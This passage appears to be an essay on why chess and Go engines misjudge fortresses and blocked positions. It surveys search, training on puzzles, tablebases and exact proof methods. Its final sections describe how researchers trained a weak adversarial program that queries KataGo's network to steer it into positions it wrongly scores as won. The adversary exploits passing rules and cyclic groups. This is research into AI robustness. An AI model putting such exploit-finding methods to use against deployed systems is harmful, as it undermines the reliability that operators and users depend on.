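where Q(a) is the move's average value so far, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the position, and P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. C grows slowly with the size of the search. Suppose the network gives a drawing sacrifice a probability of 1 percent, and the sacrifice keeps looking 0.2 worse than the best move on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With C at 5, the sacrifice gets only about 250 of the first million simulations. If the fortress takes ten accurate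 moves to build, 250 simulations will probably not get that far. A search 100 times as large would give the sacrifice only ten times as many visits if C stayed the same.

*Chess AI* (2021) measured this kind of neglect in Plaskett's puzzle, a position that contains a forced checkmate but no fortress. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. It spent 92.5 percent of them on lines that begin with the capture of a pawn on e3, and 7.4 percent on lines that begin with the correct check on f6. The network had initially given the capture only about twice the probability of the check, 15.8 percent against 7.4 percent. The imbalance grew because White has to give up a bishop before the mate, and the value rises only once the search has found the whole mating line.

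Steingrimsson got better results by considering several of Leela's top moves instead of just the first, and by guiding the engine through the stages of a solution. Guiding the engine requires knowing the solution already, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for play. Neither method corrects a wrong value for a finished fortress, where there may be no better move to find.

The network outputs move probabilities and values separately, so one can be wrong when the other is right. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes an artificial position, modelled on the counting game Nim, in which Leela's network correctly gave the winning move a 90.3 percent chance of success but assigned the highest move probability to a weaker move.

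### Leela's newer networks

Leela has since replaced its convolutional networks, which mostly combine information from neighbouring squares, with transformers, which can relate any two squares directly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives the clearest published example of the improvement, a fortress that the transformer rated a probable draw without any search. Stockfish scored the same position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves.

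That network learned from roughly 100 billion positions in 500 million self-play games. It also passed a small test like Steingrimsson's, but with a trapped rook instead of a fortress. In one position, Black can trap White's rook on b3 by pushing a pawn, and the network ranked that push first, at 37 percent. When the researchers removed the white pawn on b2, the push no longer trapped the rook, and the network's figure for it fell to 4.76 percent.

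In April 2025 Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress against Stockfish. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, writes that Stockfish had rated its position as practically a certain win, but its queen and rooks could not break through. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves, then gave up a rook to open the position, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. Leela had to value the fortress correctly before it existed, at the end of a line that began with the loss of its queen, which is much harder than recognising a fortress already on the board.

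*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which how strongly the network relates one square to another depends on the position. The paper mentions closed positions as a reason for the design, because locked pawns weaken the connection between distant squares. Leela was more than 100 Elo stronger with a network of this kind than with a convolutional network of similar size. The paper's tests measured playing strength, puzzle solving and the prediction of human moves, and none of them isolates fortresses.

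The two games against Stockfish therefore show that Leela's newer networks can recognise some fortresses, but they don't show how many. Both games are known because Leela succeeded, and nobody would have picked out a game in which both engines misjudged a fortress in the same way.

### The Penrose position

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, meant to defeat computers but be easy for people. As in the variation described earlier, Black's queen and rooks are stuck and its three bishops move only on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), White only has to avoid capturing a rook or moving the c6 pawn.

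Engines gave Black an enormous advantage. Fritz 13 put it at 31.72 pawns, and Houdini 5 at 24.91 after 34 plies. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes.

Penrose linked the position to his view that the human mind can do things no computer can, possibly because the brain depends on quantum effects. The institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved the puzzle quickly. Its director, James Tagg, said that the puzzle requires more calculations than even today's supercomputers can do (Futility Closet, 2020).

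Tagg's claim holds only for a program that searches line by line. If White's king stays on light squares, it has 23 squares available, and the three bishops can stand on the 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways. With either side to move, that makes 119,600 positions. In every one, the king can reach another light square, where no bishop can attack it, and the bishops cannot capture White's pawns, which are also all on light squares. A program could check all of these positions in well under a second.

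The engines seem to fail because of the number of free bishops. When ChessBase removed two of them, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds, but with only one removed it did not find the draw in a reasonable time. By the same count, there are about 1,200 positions with one bishop and 15,000 with two. *Diversifying AI* reports a similar pattern for Stockfish and suggests that engines go wrong above some threshold of material. The paper's own examples don't fit that explanation, because Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had a queen, two rooks and one bishop (22 points on the simple scale) but missed it when Black had three rooks and two bishops (21 points).

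The position also shows why random games would be a poor guide. White starts with seven legal moves. Four are king moves to light squares, which draw, and three are pawn moves, which lose. If that ratio held, a player moving at random would keep the fortress for ten moves only about 0.4 percent of the time.

Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, objected that an engine playing White would easily hold the draw despite its terrible score. He admitted that he had not checked whether older engines might capture a rook. He suggested a better test, a study he had published in 1992 in which White gives up both bishops to close a wall of pawns. He repeated in *On human and computer intelligence in chess* (Friedel, 2017) that engines choose the wrong first move in this study and lose. The Leela post included the same study as one that computers still could not solve.

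Friedel also published a letter from the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had worked on Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Years earlier, Illescas had suggested to a colleague from the project that a position has no win if the best moves all have exactly the same value and that value stays stable. This is close to Guid and Bratko's test, and Rybka's flat scores in the endgame of king and rook against king are a counterexample. Illescas also sent a fortress study of his own, whose earlier version shows that even an expert composer can misjudge a fortress. He first believed that version, from 2006, was a draw, but later found a rook move that gives Black good winning chances.

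### Starting self-play from the puzzles

DeepMind's *Diversifying AI* tested whether AlphaZero could learn positions like Penrose's. Its Penrose set has 53 positions: 29 based on two positions by Penrose, 18 blocked positions composed by the researchers, and six taken from earlier collections of fortresses. An answer counts as correct if the program's value after search is within 0.25 of the true value, which is 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. In a second collection, the Challenge set, the program must find the correct moves in longer puzzles, several of which require building a fortress.

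The researchers first trained AlphaZero in the ordinary way. In a second run, half of the training games started from the normal opening position and half from a randomly chosen puzzle, without its solution. Three further runs each kept the previous run's setup and added one change: starting positions from the middle of the Challenge puzzles, more randomness in the first 15 moves of each game, and different values of the half-move clock.

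| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Positions from the middle of puzzles added | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random moves added | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Different half-move clocks added | 94.11% | 100% |

This training can correct a false value because the target is the result of a finished game. If AlphaZero plays both sides of a fortress until the fifty-move rule ends the game, it receives the result of a draw, whatever value its search displayed along the way. For a game with result *z*, the training reduces

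$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

where *v* is the network's value, p_a is the probability it gives to move *a*, and π_a is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The first term compares the value with the result. The second still copies the search, so a search that prefers a losing capture can keep teaching the network to make it. The defender therefore has to find the right moves often enough for the draws to appear.

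The last step in the table came from changing the half-move clock. The puzzles had always started with the clock at zero, and the final run also used 20, 40, 60 and 80. On the Penrose set, this change corrected the last two positions. With the clock at 80, the draw is only 20 plies away, so the program can learn it more easily. It may then be able to use the values it learned there when it searches from lower counts, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

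The researchers also compared the ordinarily trained network's values before and after search in two positions. In the first, which is based on Penrose's idea, White has only two legal moves, and both draw. The network initially evaluated this position as a win for White, but search corrected the value to a draw. In the original Penrose position, the network again started with a win for White, but search changed the value to a loss. The number of free pieces may explain the difference. In the first position, Black can move only the king and one bishop, so a search soon runs into repetitions. In the second, Black has three free bishops and White has three losing moves available.

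These values were less stable than an engine's score in the wall of sixteen pawns. The network evaluated these positions as wins for White despite Black's huge material advantage, probably because it had seen nothing like them. Search can change such a value without correcting it. In one Challenge puzzle, the network correctly valued the best move as a draw before search, but after search it valued every move as a loss. The version trained on the puzzles gave correct values before and after search in both Penrose positions and distinguished the drawing moves from the losing ones.

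### How far the learning carries over

To test whether AlphaZero could recognise positions it had not trained on, the researchers ran two more experiments, each with 36 positions from the Penrose set for training and 17 for testing. In the first, they split the set at random, and AlphaZero valued 15 of the 17 test positions correctly (88.24 percent). In the second, they tested it on the best-known Penrose position and its variations, and trained it on the rest of the set, including the variations of the other Penrose position. It valued two of the 17 correctly (11.76 percent).

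The score of 88.24 percent on the random split does not establish that AlphaZero had learned what makes a fortress hold. Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87 percent on the whole set and about the same on a random sample. Many test positions in the random split were also variations of positions used in training.

The second result is more informative. Fifteen of those 17 test positions are draws, so always answering "draw" would have scored 88.24 percent. AlphaZero got only two right, although 31 of its 36 training positions were draws. It had evidently not learned to call every strange position a draw, and what it had learned about the other fortresses did not carry over to this one. Seventeen positions is a small sample, but the gap between 15 and two is too large to attribute to chance.

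The version trained on the full set got 51 positions right (96.23 percent). These must include at least five of the seven that are not draws, so it learned more than to always answer "draw".

Training on the puzzles clearly helped, but the starting figure of 3.64 percent comes from a quick training setup, which the researchers used for all the experiments above and describe as much weaker. A fully trained version scored 40.88 percent on the Penrose set with the same million simulations. The percentages also fit sets of 55 Penrose positions and 17 Challenge puzzles, whereas the appendix lists 53 and 15, so the sets may have changed between experiments.

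More search helped AlphaZero only a little. Increasing the number of simulations from one million to 100 million raised the fully trained version's score from 40.88 to 45.28 percent, a gain of about two positions. Increasing Stockfish 15's time per move from two minutes to 20 raised its score from 42.3 to 56.6 percent. Crystal, which has code for detecting fortresses, reached 58.49 percent. One would expect AlphaZero's smaller gain if draws by rule enter an MCTS average only gradually.

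### A team of different players

Steingrimsson had suggested that programs with different skills might together solve more fortresses. *Diversifying AI* tested this with a team of up to ten players that share one network. An extra input identifies which player is moving, and each player can develop its own style. During training, every player except the first received a reward for placing its pieces differently from the others.

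For player *i*, let ψ_i record how often each kind of piece stands on each square in its games, and let ψ_j be the same record for the most similar other player. If φ describes the current position, the reward is

$$r_i=\left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j).$$

When the two players are too similar, this rewards player *i* for reaching positions typical of its own games and not of the other player's. The reward falls to zero when the difference between the players reaches ℓ₀, and beyond that it pushes them to become more similar. The players are also rewarded for winning, so they can't become different just by playing badly.

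The researchers let every player on the team search the position and compared several rules for choosing one player's answer, such as picking the player with the highest value or the most visits to a single move. Their preferred rule, called Gap, takes all players whose values are within a small margin of the highest and picks the one with the lowest value. This reduces the risk of choosing a player just because it is too optimistic.

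A rule based on the highest value cannot work for both sides of a fortress. When some players correctly rate the position a draw and others do not, the highest value is right for the defender (a draw rather than a loss) but wrong for the attacker (a win rather than a draw). The Gap rule avoids this error only if the values are close together.

On the Penrose set, the team improved on AlphaZero, but choosing among its players added nothing in the largest test. These are the results with full training and 100 million simulations:

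| Program | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45.28% |
| First player of the team | 50.31% |
| Player chosen by the Gap rule | 49.69% |
| At least one player correct | 54.72% |

The last row uses the correct answers to pick the player, so it is an upper limit, not a usable method. Luck raises this limit, because with only three possible values, ten players with varied estimates will sometimes include the right one by chance. With the quick training setup, the Gap rule gained 2.94 percentage points over the first player, out of a possible 9.86.

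Some players solved Penrose positions that AlphaZero could not, even though these players had not trained on them. Varied experience can therefore help with unfamiliar positions. But a user analysing a new fortress would see several players disagree and have no reliable way to tell which is right. The disagreement could still be a useful warning, and it would be missing only when every player makes the same mistake.

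The team did better in ordinary games, where it gained about 50 Elo over AlphaZero. In those games, the researchers chose a player for each opening based on its results in other games with that opening. This method doesn't work for an unfamiliar fortress, which has no earlier results.

### Missing data, too little exploration or a limit of the method

*Diversifying AI* concludes that nothing fundamental prevents AlphaZero from solving these puzzles. It attributes the failures to positions unlike the training data and to insufficient exploration.

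The results separate these two causes fairly well. Starting games from the puzzles greatly raised the score on both sets, which points to missing data. The two changes meant to improve exploration raised the Challenge score from 76.47 to 94.11 percent but did not improve the Penrose score. Exploration matters most when the program has to find a long series of moves, such as the sacrifices that build a fortress. To value a fortress that already exists, the program mainly needs to have seen enough similar positions end in a draw. This matches the two failures in Steingrimsson's test.

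If networks fail on fortresses that are missing from their training data, that would also explain why the newer Leela networks recognise fortresses from real games. Such fortresses probably occur occasionally in 100 billion self-play positions, whereas Penrose's fortress almost certainly never does. This explanation is hard to confirm because the newer networks differ from the old ones in design as well as in training.

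*Impartial Games* gives some reason to suspect a deeper limit. In the positions it studies, the right move depends on whether the number of remaining moves is odd or even, and the network has trouble ranking the candidate moves. Some fortresses also depend on a single move, like the bishop sacrifice in the Leela post. But AlphaZero eventually valued all 53 Penrose positions correctly, including pairs that differ by one bishop. The network can clearly store the right answers, so any limit would be in how well it generalises from a few examples.

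Penrose's stronger claim, that such positions are beyond computation, is wrong because chess is finite and his own position has few enough relevant arrangements to check one by one. A program trained by trial and error also learned to value it correctly. Neither result shows what human understanding consists of, and the researchers agree that people still recognise some fortresses that AlphaZero does not.

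"Nothing fundamental" is therefore correct for any fortress that someone has already found. The training needed no solutions, but it did need positions that people had collected or composed because engines failed on them. Adversarial training in Go goes further by using opponents trained to find a program's weaknesses. In the chess experiment, half of all training games started from fewer than 70 puzzles. Devoting that many games to every new kind of fortress would leave little time for ordinary chess, and the test on the second Penrose position suggests that learning one kind may help little with the next.

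## Programs that prove the draw instead of estimating it

A program that can prove a position is a draw does not have to learn the fortress from its own games. The most thorough method is retrograde analysis, which starts from checkmate and works backwards through every position with a given set of pieces. Other methods look for one feature that rules out a win, such as a pawn wall that no king can cross.

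### Working backwards from checkmate

The program lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black, and marks positions as won or lost for the side to move:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a lost position.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a won position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds no new marks. The unmarked positions are draws.

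Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program first needs finished tables for the resulting sets. It also has to handle stalemates separately, because a player without legal moves would otherwise meet the condition in step 3. The program marks positions in order of their distance from checkmate, so a position's first mark also gives the length of the shortest forced win, as Étienne (2023) explains in *How would I detect dead position in a tablebase*.

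The corner fortress is an example of what this achieves. In every row below, White has a king on b6 and a light-squared bishop on e4, where it attacks a8.

| Black king | White pawn | To move | Light-squared bishop | Dark-squared bishop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c8 | a7 | White | won, the pawn promotes | won, the pawn promotes |
| b8 | a7 | Black | lost, c8 is the only move | no mark, a8 is also free |
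| b8 | a6 | White | won by pushing the pawn | no mark |
| a8 | a6 | Black | lost, b8 is the only move | no mark |

With the light-squared bishop, each mark leads to the next until the program marks the corner position as won. With the dark-squared bishop, the marks stop at the second row. The program could mark that position as lost only after marking the position with Black's king on a8 as won. But with the king on a8, every White move either stalemates Black or lets Black take the pawn or keep moving back and forth near the corner. The program could mark each of these positions only after marking another of them, so it never marks any.

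Retrograde analysis records a win only if one side can force checkmate from the position. It assigns no value to the extra bishop and pawn that give a forward search its +4.2.

### How far the tables reach

A tablebase stores the results. Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, wrote the generator for the Syzygy tables that most engines use, and Bojun Guo ran it on machines with 1.5 terabytes of memory. They finished the set for up to seven pieces, including kings, in 2018, and revoof announced it in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

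An eighth piece multiplies the number of legal positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10^16. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from February 2026, describes a partial set of eight-piece tables that avoids most of this growth by covering only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, so any move that is not a capture leads to another position in the set, and any capture leads to a seven-piece table that already exists. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas could therefore build this set without the other eight-piece tables. It contains only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice, and it takes up 63 tebibytes.

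The choice suits fortresses, many of which depend on pawns that block each other. The table also shows that White could have won a 2000 endgame between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky that would normally count as a draw.

The full eight-piece set is much further off. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy presented a program in May 2026 that can build the tables on an ordinary computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. One of its first two tables, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours, and its counts of wins, draws and losses matched Bourzutschky's. The complete set has 2,520 tables, and the largest could take weeks each. syzygy estimated that the set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, asked who would want to host it, and did not expect it to be finished before the end of 2030.

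The number of pieces can be a misleading measure of difficulty. The wall of sixteen pawns has 19 pieces but only 11,520 positions, whereas a general tablebase must also include every other arrangement of the same pieces.

The Syzygy tables take the fifty-move rule into account, but the new eight-piece tables count the moves to the next capture, promotion or checkmate, so some of their wins may be draws under the rule. Lichess warns users when a win is uncertain for this reason.

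The Lichess server speeds up its lookups by guessing the winner from the material. If the guess is correct, it doesn't have to read a second entry. A draw always takes two lookups. The guess is wrong for a fortress, but this adds only a little time because the answer still comes from the table.

### Tables during search and training

When a line in a search reaches a position in the tablebase, the engine can use the exact result instead of its static evaluation. Stockfish did this in a ten-piece endgame that Ajedrecista, Uski and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Tablebase suggestion*. With tables for up to five pieces, Stockfish 18 made about 4.5 million successful lookups while searching 1.2 billion positions, but most lines still ended in estimates. It scored the only drawing move at 0.00 at depth 92, as low as −0.30 during the next iteration, and 0.00 again at depth 94.

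Table lookups help least in a fortress with many pieces. Only captures reduce the number of pieces, and in a blocked position there may be nothing to capture without giving up material. In that case the search never reaches the tables, however deep it goes. Lookups are much more useful when the defender can trade down into a fortress with few pieces, because the search finds the exact draw at the end of the line and the engine can play for it or avoid it.

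The tables add little playing strength. In 50,000 fast games that Jouni Uski reported, Stockfish was 1.3 Elo stronger with six-piece tables than without them, with a margin of error of 1.5. Stockfish presumably plays most of the endings they cover well enough already, and reading a table takes time.

Tablebases can also correct training data. Suppose a self-play game ends early as a win for White because both copies of the engine score the corner fortress at +4. A program can look up the final position in a tablebase and change the result to a draw before the network trains on the game. In the same discussion, Guy Russo wrote that networks were trained with tablebase data and that eight-piece tables could improve that data.

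Relabelling is exact only for positions in the table. For an earlier position in the same game, such as one with 12 pieces, the corrected result is the right label only if neither side later made a mistake that changed the outcome. A blockade that never comes down to seven pieces keeps the game's original result as its label.

### Pawn walls that no king can cross

Pawn endings, in which each side has only a king and pawns, allow a cheaper proof. Tabibi, Felner and Netanyahu (2004) developed a test that checks whether the pawns keep the stronger side's king out, and then whether the blockade is permanent. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Blockage Detection* gives a simplified version in code. If White is the stronger side, it works like this:

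1. Find the white pawns that stand directly in front of a black pawn. Stop if there are fewer than three.
2. Build a fence from these pawns, any white pawns stuck behind them, and all squares that black pawns attack.
3. Starting from White's side of the board, spread to every square a king could reach without crossing the fence. If this includes an undefended black pawn, remove that pawn and rebuild the fence.
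4. If the spreading stops before it gets past the fence, the white king is shut in. The black king has to be on the other side.

The wiki's opening example has a white king on d2 and white pawns on b4, d5, e6, f3, f5 and h4. Black has a king on e8 and pawns on b5, d6, f6 and h5. White is two pawns ahead, and no black pawn can stop the pawn on e6. But four pairs of pawns are locked, and the black pawns attack a4, c4, g4, c5, e5 and g5, so White's king can reach only the first three ranks and the squares d4, e4 and f4. If the e-pawn advances, Black's king takes it.

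The wiki's code omits two checks that a proof needs. Black must have a spare king move, or the obligation to move could break the defence, and White must have no pawn push or capture that opens the wall. Without these checks, an engine would sometimes score a won position as a draw. Tabibi and colleagues' full method includes cases where pawns can still move or capture.

Even a correct test proves only that White cannot win. White might still lose, so the engine treats a draw as the upper limit on White's score. If White already has at least a draw from another line, the search stops and returns a draw score. Otherwise it continues, but treats any score better than a draw as a draw.

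Tabibi and colleagues reported that the method detects a large set of blockages "with practically no additional overhead". David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008), in *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, list it among the search techniques of Falcon, a grandmaster-level engine that had played in two world computer championships. They do not measure how much it added to Falcon's strength. The method would not have helped Rybka against Nakamura, because it applies only when kings and pawns are the only pieces on the board.

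### Positions that cannot be won at all

Some positions are so blocked that a player could not give checkmate even if the opponent helped. Chess websites need to recognise these positions because a player whose clock runs out normally loses, but the game is a draw if no series of legal moves could lead to checkmate by the opponent.

Deciding whether a cooperative checkmate, or helpmate, exists looks difficult. Demaine and three co-authors proved in 2020 that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Positions from actual games are easier. In *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability*, Ambrona (2022) introduced a method that finds a helpmate or proves that none exists, and used it to identify every wrongly decided game among more than 3 billion on Lichess.

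According to *chasolver 3.0.0*, CHA-Solver's documentation of the current program, the program has since resolved every timeout in more than 7 billion games. The full search takes 33 microseconds per position on average, about a tenth of the 325 microseconds reported in the Lichess forum thread *unwinnability analyzer*. Any answer the program gives is provably correct. There is no known legal position that it fails to resolve, but nobody has proved that it will always find an answer.

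One of its examples is a Lichess game in which each side had a bishop and five pawns, with the pawns locked together. White ran out of time and lost. The solver proves that Black could never have given checkmate, so the game should have been a draw. It also finds a sequence of moves that ends with White checkmating Black if Black cooperates.

Most fortresses are like White's side of that example. In the corner fortress, Black can leave the corner, let the pawn promote and be checkmated. In the wall of sixteen pawns, Black can open the wall by taking the rook. The solver would correctly report that White can win both positions, since it checks whether any sequence of moves leads to checkmate. To recognise a fortress, a program has to determine whether White can checkmate against every defence.

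A proof that a position is unwinnable also proves that White cannot force a win, but failing to find such a proof does not show whether the position is a fortress. *How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, 2026) describes a more relevant algorithm, which searches for a strategy that never loses. Romano warns that it may not find one quickly in practice.

### Crystal

The Chessprogramming Wiki describes Crystal as a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis released in 2019. It includes code for detecting fortresses and skips or shortens unpromising lines less aggressively than Stockfish does. *Diversifying AI* compares Crystal with standard engines on the Penrose set, the Challenge set and Hard Talkchess, a collection of 200 difficult positions from computer chess enthusiasts. Each engine used 16 processor threads.

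| Puzzle set | Time per move | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 2 minutes | 30.4% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
| Penrose | 20 minutes | 32.2% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Challenge | 2 minutes | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Challenge | 20 minutes | 46.7% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Hard Talkchess | 2 minutes | 56.7% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Hard Talkchess | 20 minutes | 73.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% |

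Crystal's advantage was clearest on the Penrose set at two minutes, where it solved six or seven more of the 53 positions than Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes the difference shrank to one position, so Crystal seems mainly to reach the right value sooner. It still misjudged about 22 positions after 20 minutes, so its detection code evidently misses many kinds of fortress. The comparison also doesn't show how much of Crystal's advantage comes from that code and how much from searching more lines.

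Crystal gives up a little playing strength. Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2023) put Crystal 7 at 3772 Elo in December, 18 points below Stockfish 16. Two months later, Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2024) put it 23 points below Stockfish 16 and 72 below the new Stockfish 16.1. A 23-point gap means an expected score of about 47 percent. Again, some of this loss may come from Crystal's other changes to the search.

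The need to keep up with Stockfish may be a bigger drawback. In the TalkChess thread *Crystal 8* (jshriver, jhellis3 and Martan, 2024), Ellis reported that Crystal performed significantly worse after he merged Stockfish's latest changes. He thought that the most likely cause was his own mistake, but that the two searches might also have grown so different that values tuned for Stockfish no longer suited Crystal. He lacked the resources to retune them. He released Crystal 9 in 2025 and was unsure whether there would be another version.

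### The cost of checking

A proof removes all doubt about the positions it covers, but the test takes time in every position where an engine runs it. If doubling an engine's thinking time adds 50 Elo, a 0.5 percent slowdown would cancel the 0.35 Elo that a fortress test gains by saving half a point in every 1,000 games.

Few exact tests take so little computation. The unwinnability solver's fast mode takes 1.4 microseconds per position. In Ajedrecista's endgame, Stockfish spent about the same processor time on each position in total. The two figures come from different computers, but running even the fast mode on every position would probably cut Stockfish's speed roughly in half, and the fast mode would miss most fortresses.

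Engines save time by checking a simple condition before attempting a proof. They consult a tablebase only when few pieces remain, and the blockage test stops immediately if fewer than three pairs of pawns are locked. These conditions also limit what the tests can find. None of the tests covers a position with a rook, nine locked pawns and one gap in the pawn wall, so the engine falls back on its estimate.

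Someone analysing a single position can use a much slower proof. FinalGen, developed by Pedro Pérez Romero in 2012, builds a table from scratch for one endgame at a time, provided each side has exactly one piece besides its king and pawns. According to Lichess, it was the first program to resolve a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Black's only drawing move was a bishop retreat to the corner, and analysts took about thirty years to establish that every other move lost.

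## KataGo: a Go program sure of winning with a group about to be captured

Most of the fortresses in the earlier sections came from players and composers who already knew that engines misjudge them. For Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find errors on its own in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The program they trained loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97 percent of games by steering it into positions that KataGo scored as near-certain wins and then lost.

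### Groups, liberties and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and removed from the board.

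A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed loop. In the games described here, the loop has a few enemy stones inside it. KataGo builds the loop, and its opponent then surrounds it from outside, so that it slowly runs out of liberties. KataGo could usually save the loop by capturing the stones inside, which also have few liberties.

### Training a weak player to beat a strong one

KataGo learns from self-play and chooses its moves by MCTS with a value network, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program with a much smaller network. The adversary played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

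In its search, the adversary looked for its own moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. It could therefore find lines that work only because KataGo answers them badly, which an ordinary search would reject. The adversary had to be able to run KataGo's network on chosen positions, but it didn't need access to the network's weights.

The adversary started training against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search, because a beginner that loses every game has little to learn from. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more. By the end, KataGo was using 131,072 simulations per move (the Go papers call them visits). Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

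The first adversary used a simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind. KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but under the computer rules in use, an area did not count if a few enemy stones remained inside it. In 250 such games without search, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won 1.2 percent of them. The adversary's small network predicted a win for the adversary 98.6 percent of the time, and the adversary won 98.8 percent of the games. A small network can therefore value these positions correctly if it has trained on them.

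This trick failed once KataGo used 32 simulations, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and this one learned to build loops. It also beat KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
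| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with more than about 128 simulations plays better than any human. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two win rates have margins of error of 11 or 12 percentage points because they come from only 50 games each.

The adversary is a poor player. After more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it had a novice's rank, and *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Wang, also a novice, beat it twice. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo cannot describe this cycle, because it gives each player a single number and predicts every result from the difference between the two players' numbers.

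### A forecast above 99 percent

KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. In one randomly chosen game, the prediction jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272. The adversary's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly.

Wang and colleagues analysed a game in which KataGo used 1,600 simulations. Before move 10, KataGo already put its chance of winning above 90 percent. On move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounded it with a loop of stones. From move 74 the adversary spent more than 100 moves closing in on the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

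For most of such a game, KataGo's high forecast is correct in the sense that KataGo would win with correct play. That stops being true once the loop can't be saved, yet *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes KataGo as still confident many moves later. Even the earlier forecasts predicted the actual result poorly, because KataGo was going to miss its chances to save the loop. A chess engine's score in a fortress is wrong from the start, both as a measure of the result under correct play and as a prediction of the actual result.

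Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the method from the adversary's game records. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, which was the strongest bot on the server at the time. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he had no computer help during the games. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone, and he beat KataGo at 100,000 simulations per move. The error therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, and a person can describe it and exploit it repeatedly.

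### How much search corrects the error

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this alone does not show that search corrects the value. KataGo might simply build fewer loops, or the adversary might predict its replies less accurately. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 simulations. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. They then repeated the search with larger budgets:

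| Simulations | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search helps here because the capture comes within a limited number of moves, and once a line includes it, even KataGo's network can identify which side is ahead. The wall of sixteen pawns has no comparable event, and an alpha-beta search returns the same score at 99 plies as at one. In this respect the Go error is closer to Berliner's trapped bishop. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum post about later attacks on KataGo, made a similar comparison. Some of those attacks seemed to push the collapse far enough into the future that the network did not detect a problem.

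But the adversary can make KataGo's last chance come longer before the capture. In 25 games won by an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 plies after the last chance. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo at ten million simulations, the average was 8.4 plies. Wang and colleagues also took five last-chance positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million simulations and let it search each with a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

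Even a billion simulations can miss a capture this close. With 150 legal moves at each turn, a billion simulations spread evenly would cover only about four plies. KataGo searches much deeper along the moves its network recommends, but the network rates the loop as safe and probably gives the capturing line little weight, as Leela's network did with the sacrifices that build a fortress.

### Inside the network

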